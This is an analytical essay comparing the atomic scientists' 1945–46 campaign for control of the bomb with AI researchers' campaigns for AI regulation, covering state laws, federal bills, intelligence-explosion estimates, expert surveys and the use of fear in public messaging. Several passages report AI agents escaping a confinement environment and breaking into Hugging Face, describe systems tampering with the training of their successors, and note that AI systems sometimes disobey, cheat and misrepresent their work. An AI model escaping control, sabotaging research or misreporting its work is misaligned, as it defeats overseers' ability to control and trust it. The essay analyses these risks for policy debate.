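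The AI scientists did worse here than the atomic scientists did in 1946, partly because of their circumstances. The atomic scientists first had to stop a bill, which is easier in the American system than passing one. Their opponent was a government department that had failed to consult the rest of the administration, and no private company stood to lose money if they won. President Truman eventually endorsed a civilian commission. Wiener's supporters had to pass a new law over the opposition of some of the richest companies in the world and persuade a governor whose state depended on those companies for taxes and jobs. The legislature passed the bill, which is more than most AI campaigns have achieved, but the governor vetoed it.

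A closer parallel to the defeat of May–Johnson came in Washington a year later, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) records the vote, which took place on 1 July 2025. The moratorium would have blocked the only legislation AI safety advocates had any prospect of winning. AI safety groups had campaigned against it, but 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, child-safety groups and people in the music industry had also opposed it. Unlike the atomic scientists, who started the opposition to May–Johnson in 1945, AI researchers were a small part of the opposition to the moratorium.

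### The state laws

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, to advise him on frontier AI. Wiener drew on their report for a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. Large developers must now publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, and they may not retaliate against employees who raise safety concerns. SB 53 left out the vetoed bill's duty of care, outside audits and shutdown requirement. As in 1946, the advocates got a law by giving up much of what they had wanted in it.

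Other states followed. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to the Californian law, and it takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has since passed its own law on frontier AI. In Utah, a Republican legislator proposed requiring public safety plans and incident reports from the largest developers, and a House committee approved his bill without dissent. It failed in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

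The scientists' influence is easiest to trace in California, where the same senator wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and an organisation led by AI safety researchers helped to shape the first. Without SB 1047, California would probably not have had the expert group or SB 53, at least not so soon. In New York, Hinton and Bengio supported the RAISE Act, but California's example and industry pressure on the governor influenced the final text considerably. The scientists' influence becomes less direct with each state that copies an existing law.

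These laws are also much smaller achievements than the Atomic Energy Act, which put a whole industry under a civilian commission nationwide. The Californian law mostly requires companies to disclose their own safety plans and report when something goes wrong, and Congress could still override it.

### Washington

Federal action before 2025 came mainly from the executive branch. Transformer credits the inside approach with contributing to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, the British institute that tests frontier models, and parts of the European Union's AI Act. Biden's order required developers to share some safety information, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. The atomic scientists had secured their commission through a statute, which a president could not revoke alone.

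When a reporter asked Trump on 13 September 2026 whether the AI industry should slow down or face stricter rules, he replied that "whoever wins AI wins". The next day he said that the only control AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to an opinion piece in Common Dreams (2026). But on 29 September he signed the White House Accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. The companies agreed to have internal and external auditors assess safety. The Associated Press describes the accord as voluntary. It has no formal enforcement mechanism, but it leaves room for later regulation.

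The accord should not be counted as a victory for the scientists' campaign. It came two months after *Pacing the Frontier*, but also two months after the attack on Hugging Face and two weeks after the heads of several companies publicly agreed that the industry should slow down. Executives signed it, and its terms have little in common with the international effort the employees requested. The researchers behind the October letter considered voluntary commitments of this kind insufficient.

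As of early December 2026, the United States has no binding federal law on the safety of frontier AI, though there are many proposals. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state laws. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists many others. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would require independent audits and incident reports, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

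The bill originally barred states from adding their own obligations in the same areas. In November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted the changes. They also report that more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus.

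Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency was in place. The bill's aim is close to that of the Statement on Superintelligence, but it defines superintelligence more loosely than most researchers do. Its criteria include the ability to get into secured systems without authorisation, which OpenAI's agents had already shown in July.

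The scientists' influence on Congress is clearest in what legislators say. Sanders cites Hinton and "many of the most knowledgeable people in the world" for his claim that nobody can control the technology. In November, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari had asked how many more of the companies' own engineers and scientists would have to warn Congress before it acted. These statements prove only that legislators who already want regulation find the warnings useful. The bills came in a year of real security breaches and local anger over data centres, and voters had both in mind when they gave the Democrats majorities in the House and Senate.

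The new Congress meets in January 2027 and will face a president who dislikes anything that might hinder the industry. The Associated Press reports no consensus yet on what a final bill should contain. Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, will take the House seat that Pelosi is giving up.

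## How closely do the two arguments match?

The slogan "No secret; no defense; world control" leaves out a step about rival states. In full, the atomic scientists' argument runs:

1. The United States has no lasting secret, because other industrial countries can work out how to build a bomb.
2. There is no defence against atomic weapons.
3. Rival states will arm unless they agree on control first.
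4. Therefore an international authority must control atomic energy.

The AI scientists have no official version of their argument, and the extinction statement gives no reasons at all. The reasons in their longer letters and papers come to roughly this:

1. Developers can build AI systems that surpass people, perhaps soon.
2. Nobody can yet assure control of such systems.
3. No developer will stop alone.
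4. Therefore developers and governments need coordinated limits.

The test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 had shown that an atomic bomb was possible, so the atomic scientists did not have to argue the point. The AI scientists still have to argue that superintelligence is possible, and much of the dispute is about this. They also assume that rivals can catch up, which the atomic scientists stated explicitly. If nobody could copy a developer's methods, that developer could stop without losing its lead.

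### Secrets and rivals

Franck's committee had expected the American head start to last three or four years, but General Groves thought it would last far longer. He told Congress that the Soviet Union would take twenty years to build a bomb, according to Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010), and at a public meeting in December 1945 he called the bomb a problem for "our grandchildren". Houghton (2014) writes in *(W)Archives* that President Truman thought the Soviets would "never" match the American achievement. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test.

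Technical training did not guarantee a good forecast. In Marginal Revolution's list of predictions from the 1940s, many scientists expected a Soviet bomb in 1952 and some expected one in 1970. The CIA's analysts of the Soviet bomb project were nuclear physicists and engineers, many from the Manhattan Project, and their estimates got worse with time. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces these estimates from October 1946, when the analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948, the official *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gave mid-1950 as the earliest date that was "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable. The CIA repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test.

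The analysts had relied on pre-war geological surveys, which showed little good uranium ore in the Soviet Union, and had assumed that the Soviets would move no faster than the Americans had. They also discounted better evidence. In January 1947 an informant reported that a chemical works at Bitterfeld in Germany was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month to the Soviet Union, while the entire United States produced three to five tons a year. The only use for calcium of that purity on such a scale was to extract uranium metal from ore. With that much calcium, the Soviets could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, far more than their known reserves could support, but the analysts trusted the reserve figures. Franck's committee had used a cruder method, reasoning only from the size of the country, and had reached the right answer.

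Espionage makes the scientists' success look a little less impressive. Lobner notes that the first Soviet device may have been very similar to the Nagasaki bomb because of information spies passed on during the war, and a copied bomb does not prove that Soviet physicists could have developed one by themselves. But the historian David Holloway has estimated that spying saved the Soviets only a year or two. Without it, they would probably still have had a bomb by about 1951, much closer to Franck's forecast than to Groves's. Spying is also one of the reasons secrets don't last. And as Steury points out, the Soviets knew that a bomb could be made to work, an advantage that no amount of security could have taken away.

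Leads in AI are shorter. In May 2026 Edwards and Emberson, of the research institute Epoch AI, estimated that open models lagged the best closed ones by four months. Developers of open models publish the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can copy them and nobody can take them back. In an earlier estimate, Epoch found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. In September 2024 OpenAI presented a model trained to reason at length before answering, but gave few details of the training. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, with its weights and a description of its method. DeepSeek's researchers had already known that such a model was possible, as the Soviets knew in 1945 that an atomic bomb was.

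Lags measured on public tests may understate the real gap, since a company can tune a model to the tests and its rivals may have better models that they have not released. The AI scientists' own case also contains a tension. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite the four-month figure when they suggest that the spread of the technology could stop any one actor from dominating. But they also warn that if AI began to speed up its own development, which is the case that worries the AI scientists most, a modest lead could become decisive, leaving rivals unable to catch up.

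The third premise is about what rivals will do, as distinct from what they can do. The Soviet Union did arm, as the atomic scientists had predicted. Nobody can say whether an early agreement would have prevented this, because Stalin ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in 1945, before the United States had made any offer. For AI, the best evidence comes from the people the premise describes. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* said it was true of their own companies.

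Unlike the atomic race, the AI race has many American companies among its leading competitors. The United States government could bind all of them by law without consulting anyone abroad. So the premise that no developer will stop alone supports national regulation first, and it supports an international agreement only because Chinese developers are close behind. A lead of four to seven months would let the American companies slow down somewhat, but not for long.

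### Two kinds of danger

The claim that there was no defence has held up well, since even today no country could stop a large nuclear attack. Yet the nuclear powers have so far avoided the atomic war that Einstein's Emergency Committee predicted, mainly by threatening retaliation and partly, perhaps, by luck. The weakest point of the atomic argument turned out to be its unstated premise that an arms race would end in war.

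A bomb does harm when people use it or handle it carelessly. In October 1945 the physicist Edward Teller, who hoped to build a hydrogen bomb, wrote to Fermi that its danger lay not "in physical nature but in human behavior". Many warnings about AI likewise concern people who might use AI systems to attack computer networks, design viruses or seize power.

The AI scientists also warn that AI systems may act against the intentions of the people who made them, a danger with no counterpart in the atomic argument. The idea is as old as the field. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* quotes the mathematician Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that at some stage we should expect intelligent machines "to take control". Modern developers train an AI system on examples and reward it for success, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, so they cannot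 be sure that it picks up the aims they wanted.

Chan and colleagues describe how people could lose control as AI takes over AI research. People who no longer do the research lose the opportunity and the expertise to notice faults in it. A system with the wrong aims could then tamper with the training of its successors, or escape the environment its developers meant to confine it to. OpenAI's agents escaped such an environment in July, when they broke into Hugging Face. At the extreme, Chan and colleagues write, systems that keep running beyond their operators' control could marginalise humanity or wipe it out.

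Threats of retaliation deter governments, which have cities and citizens to lose, but they would not deter an AI system that no government controls. An AI developer may also not know whether its own system is safe, whereas the owner of a bomb knows quite well what it will do.

The AI scientists should have an easier task in one respect. A government in the 1940s could believe that more bombs would make its country safer, but whoever first builds an uncontrollable AI system will be among its first victims, so every government has a selfish reason to hold back. This argument only persuades governments that believe the system would be uncontrollable. Leaders who think they can control it will see an advantage in building it first, and Chan and colleagues fear that the prospect of a rival gaining that advantage could provoke a pre-emptive attack.

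### A danger that physicists could calculate

The Manhattan Project faced one danger that did not depend on anyone's intentions. Some of its scientists worried that the heat of an atomic explosion might make the nitrogen in the air undergo nuclear fusion, starting a reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere. They had no safe way to test this, but could calculate whether it would happen.

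Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the reasoning in Los Alamos report LA-602, dated August 1946. When nitrogen nuclei fuse, they release energy that heats the surrounding air, but the electrons in the hot air radiate energy away. The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region produces energy faster than it loses it. Where the physicists were uncertain, they made the most dangerous assumption, for example that nitrogen nuclei react about as readily as their size allows and that all the energy stays where the reaction releases it. Even with these assumptions, the losses "always overcompensate the gains", according to the summary reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. At the worst temperature, the losses were still about 1.6 times the gains, and reaching that temperature would have taken far bigger bombs than anyone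 was then considering.

The report's last paragraph acknowledges that the argument is complex and lacks a satisfactory experimental basis, and it recommends more work. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore laboratory did that work and found that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such an explosion.

Accounts conflict on how the wartime scientists saw the risk. The novelist Pearl Buck wrote in 1959 that Arthur Compton had told her he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, denied that there had ever been such a probability and called igniting the atmosphere "simply impossible". AI Impacts, which quotes both men, thinks Compton probably did set the limit, since he never disputed Buck's account. In either version, physicists agreed on how to work out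 the risk, whereas AI researchers have no agreed method for calculating the risk of extinction.

### The case for an intelligence explosion

The closest equivalent in the AI warnings is a calculation of how fast AI might improve itself. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965, as Ord (2026) recounts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design a still better machine, and so on.

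In a detailed paper published in September 2026, Chan and colleagues try to judge whether this could happen soon. Besides Hinton and Bengio, the paper's 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. All three signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI-driven progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. They concentrate on software because a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, while new chips and factories take years.

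The paper begins with what AI already does inside the companies. Anthropic has reported that AI wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also reported that the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. The best systems can complete research tasks that take experts hours or days, whereas in 2023 they could complete tasks that took seconds. If the trend since 2024 continues, they will manage projects of several months by mid-2028. The paper also acknowledges that AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat and misrepresent their work, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can do.

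If AI reached the level of expert researchers, the number of researchers would no longer limit progress. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. They estimate that a human researcher's day of work equals 500,000 tokens, so this output would be equivalent to 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies currently employ. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower.

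Whether progress would then accelerate depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In the paper's model, *A* is the quality of AI software and *E* the amount of research labour, and software improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as software improves. Once AI does all the research, better software means proportionally more labour, so *E* is proportional to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, each improvement comes faster than the one before, and if it is below 1, progress slows.

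An earlier study by Ho and Whitfill estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaged over the three, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. With those averages, each doubling of software quality would take 76 per cent as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months, and by then AI would be advancing ten times as fast as today.

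Like the calculation about the atmosphere, this one tests whether a process that feeds itself gains more in each round than it loses. The physicists could exaggerate every danger and still show that the reaction would die out, but the estimates for AI don't settle the matter in either direction. For two of the three subfields, the 90 per cent intervals for r extend well below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38. Ho and Whitfill used the number of people publishing papers in a field as a proxy for research labour. Their data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the apparent progress in software may be due to hardware.

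Chan and colleagues raise these objections themselves and add others. Experiments may need more and more computing power as models grow, and the limited data suggest that an explosion driven by software alone would be impossible in that case. A training run can also take three months or longer, regardless of how many researchers there are. They conclude that an intelligence explosion is possible and that governments should prepare for one, which seems about right given this evidence. But the calculation concerns only the speed of progress, so an r of 2 would not show whether the resulting systems would obey their makers.

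### What AI experts believe

The only evidence for the danger itself is opinion. AI Impacts, which has run several surveys of AI researchers, reported in 2023 that the median researcher put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5 to 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. The median answer was 5 per cent for the chance that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 10 per cent for the chance that human inability to control advanced AI systems would cause the same outcome.

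The outcome in the second question is only one way the first could happen, so it cannot be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, but the result still suggests that such figures reflect how worried respondents are more than a considered estimate. A larger survey by Katja Grace and colleagues in autumn 2023, of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, produced the same two medians. The averages were higher, at 16 and 19 per cent, because a minority gave very high numbers. Both surveys are now old for this field and predate the company figures that Chan and colleagues rely on.

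A chance of 5 per cent is almost 17,000 times the limit that Compton is supposed to have set. This popular comparison shows less than it appears to, because Compton's number, if he gave it, went with a physical calculation, while the researchers' numbers are guesses. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no similar past events to count and no accepted theory to derive them from. They are right about the numbers, but physics supported only the atomic scientists' premises about the weapon. Their political premises also rested on judgement, because they couldn't calculate the chance of an arms race or a nuclear war.

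The atomic scientists argued about politics, whereas AI experts disagree about the technology itself. Oppenheimer and his younger critics, for example, disagreed over the May–Johnson bill, but both sides knew what an atomic bomb would do to a city.

Yann LeCun rejects the first two premises as they apply to today's methods. He took no part in the September paper, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*. He told the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that the idea of AI soon becoming a threat to humanity was "complete B.S." He thinks language models lack a working understanding of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan, and that making them bigger will not fix this. He expects machines to surpass people eventually, but through different designs, which engineers will make safe step by step, as they did with jet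 engines. He also does not think that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. Those who worry reply that a system needs no such wish to be dangerous, because more resources and freedom from interference would help it reach almost any goal.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, shares much of LeCun's view of the limits of language models. He has argued for years that the models are unreliable reasoners and that general intelligence will need other methods as well. But he signed the 2023 pause letter, and in an essay that spring, *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, he wrote that mediocre AI can do great harm if people connect it to enough things and trust it too much. People who want to dismiss the AI scientists' campaign therefore cannot easily cite him for support, because he wants strict regulation even though he doubts that superintelligence is near.

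Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with more of the argument. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades as people worked out how to use them. They argue that safety depends on how much power people give a system, and they think people can control AI with ordinary means such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and restricted access, even if nobody learns how to give it the right aims. They also doubt that competition always punishes caution, since some self-driving car companies with poor safety records fell behind. They reject the conclusion too, warning that limits on who may build powerful AI would concentrate it in a few hands and leave society more fragile.

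The evidence of 2026 counts against some of these views more than others. A technology that carries out research tasks lasting hours or days does not look like a dead end, though LeCun could answer that it does best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result at once. Chan and colleagues agree that progress may be slower in fields such as biology, where the feedback comes from the physical world. Narayanan and Kapoor may well be right that hospitals and courts will adopt AI slowly, but at Anthropic it went from writing a few per cent of the code to most of it in 16 months. That speed matters because an intelligence explosion would start in AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor's scepticism about reliability has, however, influenced the other side. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study they co-wrote on the reliability of AI agents as evidence of what today's systems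 still get wrong.

### Which premises are weaker, and what would change that

The premise about rivals is about as strong for AI as it was for the bomb. The lead in AI is a few months, shorter than any that Franck's committee or Groves imagined, and the developers say they cannot stop alone. The premise would weaken if Chinese and open models fell several years behind, or if a leading company stopped for a long time and kept its position.

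The premise that AI will surpass people, perhaps soon, is much weaker than its atomic equivalent, because the bomb existed and superintelligence does not. But it is stronger than it was in 2023, and better data could strengthen or weaken it within a year or two. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and AI systems that do research, which would allow better estimates of r. A simpler test is whether AI advances faster as the automated share of research rises. If it doesn't, the bottlenecks are probably real. If the time between major improvements shrinks, the sceptics' position will be harder to defend.

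Good evidence supports the premise that nobody yet knows how to assure control of AI systems. It is much less certain that a failure of control would end in catastrophe, just as it was uncertain that an arms race would end in war. Independent testers could hide sabotage in an automated research project and see whether the developer's overseers find it. If the overseers caught it reliably, even with the most capable systems, this would be good evidence against the premise about control. A system that kept itself running outside its developer's computers, despite serious efforts to shut it down, would be strong evidence that the danger is real.

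More demanding proposals also need stronger premises. In 1946 the atomic scientists supported an agency that would own dangerous atomic plants worldwide, which was a great deal to ask even with a working bomb as evidence. The September paper's proposals are more modest. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary from the research centre where Chan works, lists auditors inside the companies, mandatory reports, the option to shut down risky experiments, and a possible speed limit on the growth of capabilities. A government that thinks an intelligence explosion unlikely could still reasonably adopt the reports and auditors, because they are inexpensive and would show whether it was wrong. Supporting a ban on superintelligence, as Hinton and Bengio also do, requires considerably more confidence in the first two premises.

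## Can a campaign succeed without a Hiroshima?

When the atomic scientists began lobbying Congress in October 1945, every senator they met knew that two bombs had destroyed two cities. AI researchers are warning of a catastrophe that has not happened, and some of their most distinguished colleagues think it never will.

The bomb scientists made most of their arguments before Hiroshima, in the Franck Report and Szilard's petition, but failed to persuade the government. By the end of October 1945, many of the same people had formed a federation and senators were listening to them. Their new influence came partly from the shock of the bombing and partly from being free to speak, because Hiroshima ended the secrecy that had limited them to reports and petitions sent through official channels. AI researchers, apart from employees who signed confidentiality agreements, have always had that freedom,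 so a disaster would not help them in the same way.

Hiroshima was also an awkward example for people who wanted to restrain the bomb, because most Americans saw it as a victory. According to *Fallout* (Boyer, 1998), polls that autumn showed overwhelming approval of the bombing, and newspaper editorials were almost unanimous in supporting it. President Truman told Congress that the bomb had saved the lives of untold thousands of American soldiers, and few people questioned this at the time. The bombing therefore proved the danger of the weapon but also convinced many Americans that their country was better off having it. An AI system that escaped its developers and did great damage would probably be a clearer warning, since nobody would have gained from it. But if a government won a war with the help of AI, its citizens might come to value the technology as Americans valued the bomb.

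### Fear as a method

At first the public needed little persuading to fear the bomb. Within days of Hiroshima, Freda Kirchwey, the editor of The Nation, wrote that humanity would eventually destroy itself unless a powerful international body took charge of the bomb (*This AI Panic Is Nothing New*, The Nation). In November 1945, Life magazine described an imaginary "36-Hour War" and included a drawing of Manhattan in rubble.

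The scientists set out to keep this fear alive and use it. In January 1946 Harold Urey published "I'm a Frightened Man" in Collier's, a mass-circulation weekly. He began, "I write this to frighten you," and added that all the scientists he knew were frightened too, for their lives and for the reader's. William Higinbotham of the Federation of American Scientists told readers of the New York Times Magazine that if war came, they, their house or their business might disappear in the next second. A Chicago radio station broadcast a description of an atomic attack on the city. In the broadcast's scenario, troops closed Chicago after the attack and nobody tried to identify or bury the dead.

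Boyer shows that the activists used fear deliberately. They reasoned that mass fear would lead the public to demand the abolition of atomic weapons, and they ended their frightening speeches and articles with a call for international control. The office manager of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago advised one speaker to "scare them a little" and, incidentally, to give them some science. Editors encouraged this method. In May 1947, an editor at Reader's Digest asked Oppenheimer for help with an article on radioactive warfare and wrote that it probably took a sense of fear to break public apathy.

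The scientists' use of fear had critics from the start. Niels Bohr wanted them to talk more about what people could achieve by cooperating. The cultural critic Lewis Mumford thought the louder they shouted, the less anyone would hear. In the summer of 1947 David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, complained that Americans had heard almost nothing but horror stories for two years, and he called fear "an unreliable ally". Lilienthal's job gave him a reason to want good news about atomic energy, but Bohr had no such motive.

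### What Americans thought of the bomb

On 20 October 1945, two days after the second hearing on the May–Johnson bill, Gallup released a poll on the most important problem facing the country in the coming year. Jobs came first with 42 per cent, followed by strikes and labour troubles with 32 per cent (Jackson 1946, *The Quarter's Polls*). Working out world peace got 7 per cent, and controlling the atomic bomb got 2 per cent, the same as food shortages. Hardly anyone mentioned the bomb, even though people could evidently name more than one problem, since Jackson's figures add up to more than 100 per cent.

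Yet the scientists were turning Congress against the bill in those same weeks. The people who wrote letters supporting them were a small part of the public, but there were enough of them to matter in a fight over one bill that also had opponents inside the government. International control was asking for much more, because it meant giving up an American monopoly, and a president who agreed to it would have had to defend the decision to the rest of the public.

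The public got a second look at the bomb in July 1946, when the United States exploded two at Bikini, an atoll in the Marshall Islands, to test their effect on a fleet of empty warships. The first, on 1 July, sank only five ships and disappointed many observers. David Bradley, a doctor who was there to monitor radioactivity, wrote in his log that he and his companions, miles from the target, saw no flash through their goggles and felt no impact before they noticed the cloud (Rauner Library, *Operation Crossroads*, 2012). The second bomb, set off under water on 25 July, drenched the fleet in radioactive spray, which was more alarming but much harder to show in a photograph.

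A committee of the US Social Science Research Council used the tests to study public opinion. The sociologist Leonard Cottrell chaired the planning group, and two foundations funded the work through Cornell University. Interviewers questioned people across the country in June, before the tests, and again in August. The study combined ordinary polling with intensive interviews that explored people's reasons. *Public reaction to the atomic bomb and world affairs* (Crutchfield, Campbell and colleagues, 1947) reports the results of both methods. Eberhart (1947), one of the researchers, summarised mainly the intensive interviews for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

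The Bikini tests changed public opinion little. Many people were surprised that the bombs had not sunk more ships, but they still considered the atomic bomb a weapon in a class of its own. Comparing opinion before and after the tests could not completely isolate their effect, since the American plan for international control also reached the United Nations that June. But this limitation hardly matters if neither event moved opinion much.

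By August, 98 per cent of Americans had heard of the bomb. Eberhart thought this remarkable, because a third of Americans could not say even vaguely what the United Nations was for. Few doubted the bomb's power, but half said they were not at all worried about it, many others were worried very little, and only a quarter admitted to being worried.

Only one in seven of the people who were not worried argued that the bomb was no threat to them. Most of the others accepted that it was dangerous but gave reasons for not worrying that would have fitted almost any distant problem: they were busy, they could do nothing about it, or they left it to scientists and officials. "I let the government worry about it," one of them said. Another, who picked apples for a dollar a bushel, said he had everything he needed and saw no reason to think about the bomb.

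The answers also show that the public had largely accepted the first part of the scientists' slogan, "No secret; no defense; world control". A quarter had no idea when other countries would have the bomb, but only 2 per cent said never and 5 per cent said ten years or longer. Far fewer people accepted the second part. Only a quarter believed there was no defence, while well over a third expected the United States to develop one before other countries could build a bomb. They reasoned that scientists who could invent the bomb could also invent a defence.

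People who knew of the United Nations overwhelmingly opposed giving it control of the bomb, and most of them thought this meant giving the secret to foreigners. Many had just told the interviewer that foreigners would soon have the bomb. Contrary to what the scientists had assumed, people could believe that the secret would not last and still want to keep it.

### Did fear backfire?

In January 1950, a few months after the first Soviet test, Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb, and the public strongly supported him. Boyer argues that the scientists had helped to bring this about by teaching Americans to be terrified of atomic weapons. In his account, when international control failed, frightened people either gave up or looked for safety in more and bigger bombs. He even calls the arms race and the anti-Soviet mood "rooted in the very terror" that the scientists had cultivated. His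 best evidence comes from Eugene Rabinowitch, the editor of the *Bulletin* and a leading figure in the campaign, who wrote in January 1951 that the scientists had left the public "half-educated", convinced of the bomb's power but not of the need for negotiation.

The 1946 interviews support part of this. Some people sounded resigned, and a few took comfort in thinking they would not notice if a bomb hit them. Such remarks may hide fear that people did not want to admit. But the interviews count against the idea that terror produced the support for more weapons, because most Americans were not terrified a year into the campaign. Those who wanted to keep the bomb mostly cited their trust in American science and good intentions and their distrust of Russia. Many thought the bomb had made peace easier to keep because no country would dare to start a war.

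The best long-run evidence is Graham's *The Politics of Failure* (1989), which covers more than 500 surveys from 1938 to 1988. Graham found that the public's views on arms control were fairly stable and changed in response to news events rather than to the opinions of an educated elite. If he is right, the Soviet test of 1949 and the Korean War did far more than Urey's articles to make Americans want a hydrogen bomb. He also found that people knew and cared roughly twice as much about nuclear weapons as about arms control talks. This fits Rabinowitch's complaint, but the imbalance lasted for decades after the scientists' campaign, so their choice of message can't have been its main cause.

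We cannot tell from 1946 polls why people felt as they did in 1950. Boyer's argument still supports the narrower claim that campaigners who frighten the public cannot control how people act on that fear. The charge that the scientists' fear campaign fed the arms race is much weaker, not least because Stalin had ordered his own bomb in 1945, regardless of American public opinion.

Boyer himself describes a later case in which fear worked. After American hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, scientists warned that strontium 90, a radioactive substance that can cause cancer, was drifting around the world and getting into pastures, milk and children's teeth. Public alarm became an important source of pressure for the 1963 treaty in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to test only underground. Unlike international control in 1946, the treaty addressed a harm that was already reaching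 people through their food, and governments could adopt it without giving up any bombs.

### Warnings about AI and the public

The public is uneasy about AI too. The Pew Research Center reported in September 2025 that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Pew asked specifically about AI, so people could express concern more easily than in Gallup's 1945 poll, where they had to think of the bomb themselves and rank it against jobs and strikes. Many voters could therefore be concerned about AI but still rank it low among their priorities, as they did with the bomb.

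Campaigners disagree about whether talk of extinction helps raise that place. Some critics argue that it does harm by distracting people from problems AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, a source of present harm or a benefit, then said how much various risks worried them.

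The catastrophic headlines made people worry more about catastrophe but no less about present harms. Throughout, present harms concerned them more than extinction did. Hoes concluded, in a University of Zurich statement, that discussing long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present ones. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues more broadly that one worry about AI usually adds to another.

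This is good evidence against the claim that extinction warnings distract individual readers. It is weaker evidence about politics, where issues compete for committee time and space in a bill. A legislator could worry about both bias and extinction and still have time to legislate on only one. A few headlines in an experiment also can't reproduce the years of repeated warnings that Mumford thought would make people stop listening.

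A message can also leave people's other concerns intact and still fail to move them. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. They say this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how quickly repeated doubling adds up, and see no connection between a story about the end of humanity and their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises when the message is about lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health. They work for campaigning and policy organisations and want the public to mobilise, so they had no obvious reason to play down the appeal of the strongest warnings. But a person's reaction to a message in a survey doesn't show that they would act on it, for example by writing to Congress.

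The atomic scientists partly overcame the third difficulty by describing a bomb exploding over New York or Chicago, where readers could picture their own street. This is harder to do for AI, because those who fear extinction disagree about how it would happen. The atomic example also suggests that vivid pictures are not enough. Americans in 1946 could imagine a destroyed city, but most of them left the problem to the government.

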